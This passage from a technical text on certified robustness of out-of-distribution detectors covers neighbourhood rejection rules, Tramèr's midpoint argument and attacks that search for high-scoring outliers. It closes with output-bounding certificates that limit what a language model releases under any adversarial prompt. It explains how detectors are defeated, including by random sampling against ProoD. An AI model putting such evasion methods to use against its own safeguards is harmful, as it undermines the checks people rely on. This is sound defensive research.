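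In effect, the rule turns robustness against forced false alarms into robustness against disguised outliers. The AUC it can guarantee is the probability that the lowest score in the ball around an in-distribution input exceeds the score of an unaltered outlier. An attack on the in-distribution images is designed to reduce this probability. Such an attack left HALO with an AUC of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at radius 8/255, so the rule could guarantee no more than that. HALO kept about the same AUC, 67.5%, under a direct attack on the outliers, but the rule's guarantee would extend to outliers from any source on which the score works well without an attack.

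The rule requires high lower bounds on confidence around genuine images, which the certified detectors in this literature mostly lack. Neither GOOD nor ProoD trains for such bounds. ProoD's classifier has no certificate, so its confidence could in theory drop to $1/K$ somewhere in any ball, and the rule would reject every input.

The rule is much simpler when the score has a built-in slope limit. A 1-Lipschitz score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ within the ball, so the detector accepts $x$ when $s(x)\ge t+\epsilon$. For a smoothed score, the detector raises the threshold from $t$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(t)+\epsilon/\sigma)$. If $\epsilon=\sigma/2$, a smoothed detector that accepts only scores of at least 0.69 provably rejects every alteration within that radius of any outlier with a smoothed score below 0.5, apart from sampling error. It also rejects genuine inputs that score between 0.5 and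 0.69.

### The same idea for changed labels

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar result for in-distribution images whose label an attacker tries to change. Tramèr takes a classifier that is robust at radius $\epsilon/2$ and has it reject an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ gets a different class. If an attacker moves a genuine image by $\epsilon$, the midpoint is within $\epsilon/2$ of both the original and the altered image. The classifier gives the midpoint the correct class because it is robust around the original. If it gives the altered image a wrong class, the two classes differ, so the detector rejects the altered image.

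The resulting detector resists attacks at twice the classifier's radius, but it may reject every unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy only matches the classifier's robust accuracy. Searching an input's whole neighbourhood is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr notes that a certified classifier can approximate the search by rejecting any input whose certificate fails, and that this idea was already implicit in Wong and Kolter's 2018 work.

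The midpoint argument also shows how certified balls around known outliers could complement the neighbourhood rule. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the score stays below $t$ within a radius $r$ of an outlier, and the detector rejects any input that has a point scoring below $t$ within a radius $\rho$. If an attacker moves the outlier by up to $r+\rho$, the altered image is still within $\rho$ of some point in the certified ball, so the detector rejects it. With $r=\rho=0.01$, certified outliers would be protected against changes of up to 0.02, and all other outliers that score below $t$ would be protected up to 0.01.

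In his other theorem, Tramèr proves that any detector that resists label-changing attacks at radius $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier, though a very slow one, that resists them at $\epsilon/2$. He applied this to 14 published detection defenses, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore makes it little easier to achieve the robustness on genuine images that the neighbourhood rule needs.

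### Attackers without a starting picture

Both kinds of guarantee assume the attacker wants to stay close to a particular outlier. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues pointed out that changes to an outlier don't have to be invisible. It usually takes a very large change to make an outlier look like a genuine input, and an ideal detector would reject any outlier changed less than that. The natural test is to search all valid images for one that gets a high score and clearly does not belong to the task.

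No certificate of the usual kind can rule out such an image. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around a mid-grey picture contains every valid image, including all the genuine ones. Any valid upper bound on the score in that ball is therefore at least as high as the highest genuine score, so it can't separate genuine images from outliers. A useful proof would have to exclude the genuine images, which requires a formal description of them, and anyone who had that description could use it as the detector.

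A program can search for a high-scoring outlier by maximizing the score from any starting point, but a person has to decide whether the result is an outlier. One clear outlier with a high score refutes the claim that all outliers score low. A failed search proves little, especially if the network was trained to keep its score nearly constant around outliers. The search could avoid these flat regions by starting from a genuine picture, where the score is already high, and erasing the content step by step while keeping the score above the threshold.

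There is some evidence that such images exist for ordinary networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on confident predictions for unrecognisable images.

An attacker who doesn't care which image is accepted may not need to search. At the threshold that lets 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, ProoD accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, so the chance that at least one of five random CIFAR-100 images passes is about 96%. For images of house numbers, 9.1% pass, and 25 random attempts give a 91% chance of at least one acceptance. The neighbourhood rule would reject some of these images, depending on how the score behaves around them, but its guarantee does not cover any of them.

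### Bounding outputs instead of inputs

For language models, a guarantee can cover every input by limiting the outputs. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) proposes certificates for models that serve a narrow purpose. These certificates bound the probability of an output outside that purpose for any prompt.

A simple construction shows how such a bound is possible. Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a language model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$. Let $G(y)$ be the probability of the same text under a second model, trained on texts from the intended domain, that never receives the prompt. The system draws one answer from $L$ and releases it only if $L(y\mid x)\le c\,G(y)$ for some constant $c$. Otherwise it declines to answer. Then

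$$P\big[\text{the system releases }y\mid x\big]\le c\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The attacker controls the prompt $x$, but the upper bound $c\,G(y)$ does not depend on $x$. If $G(y)=10^{-30}$ and $c=10^{6}$, no prompt can make the system release $y$ with a probability above $10^{-24}$. A certified ball, by comparison, covers only the inputs near one outlier.

The construction still depends on what the developers anticipated. Every text has a bound, but the bound is low only when the second model gives the text a low probability. Similarly, every picture has a local bound, but it may be too high to help. A short harmful text that resembles the training texts could have a high bound. The bound also does not indicate whether a prompt is unusual, so the system may answer a strange question with an ordinary but wrong sentence.

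This approach is of almost no use for an image classifier, because its outputs are always the names of its own classes. When a CIFAR-10 network labels a chimpanzee "dog", it produces one of its normal outputs even though the input is out of distribution.
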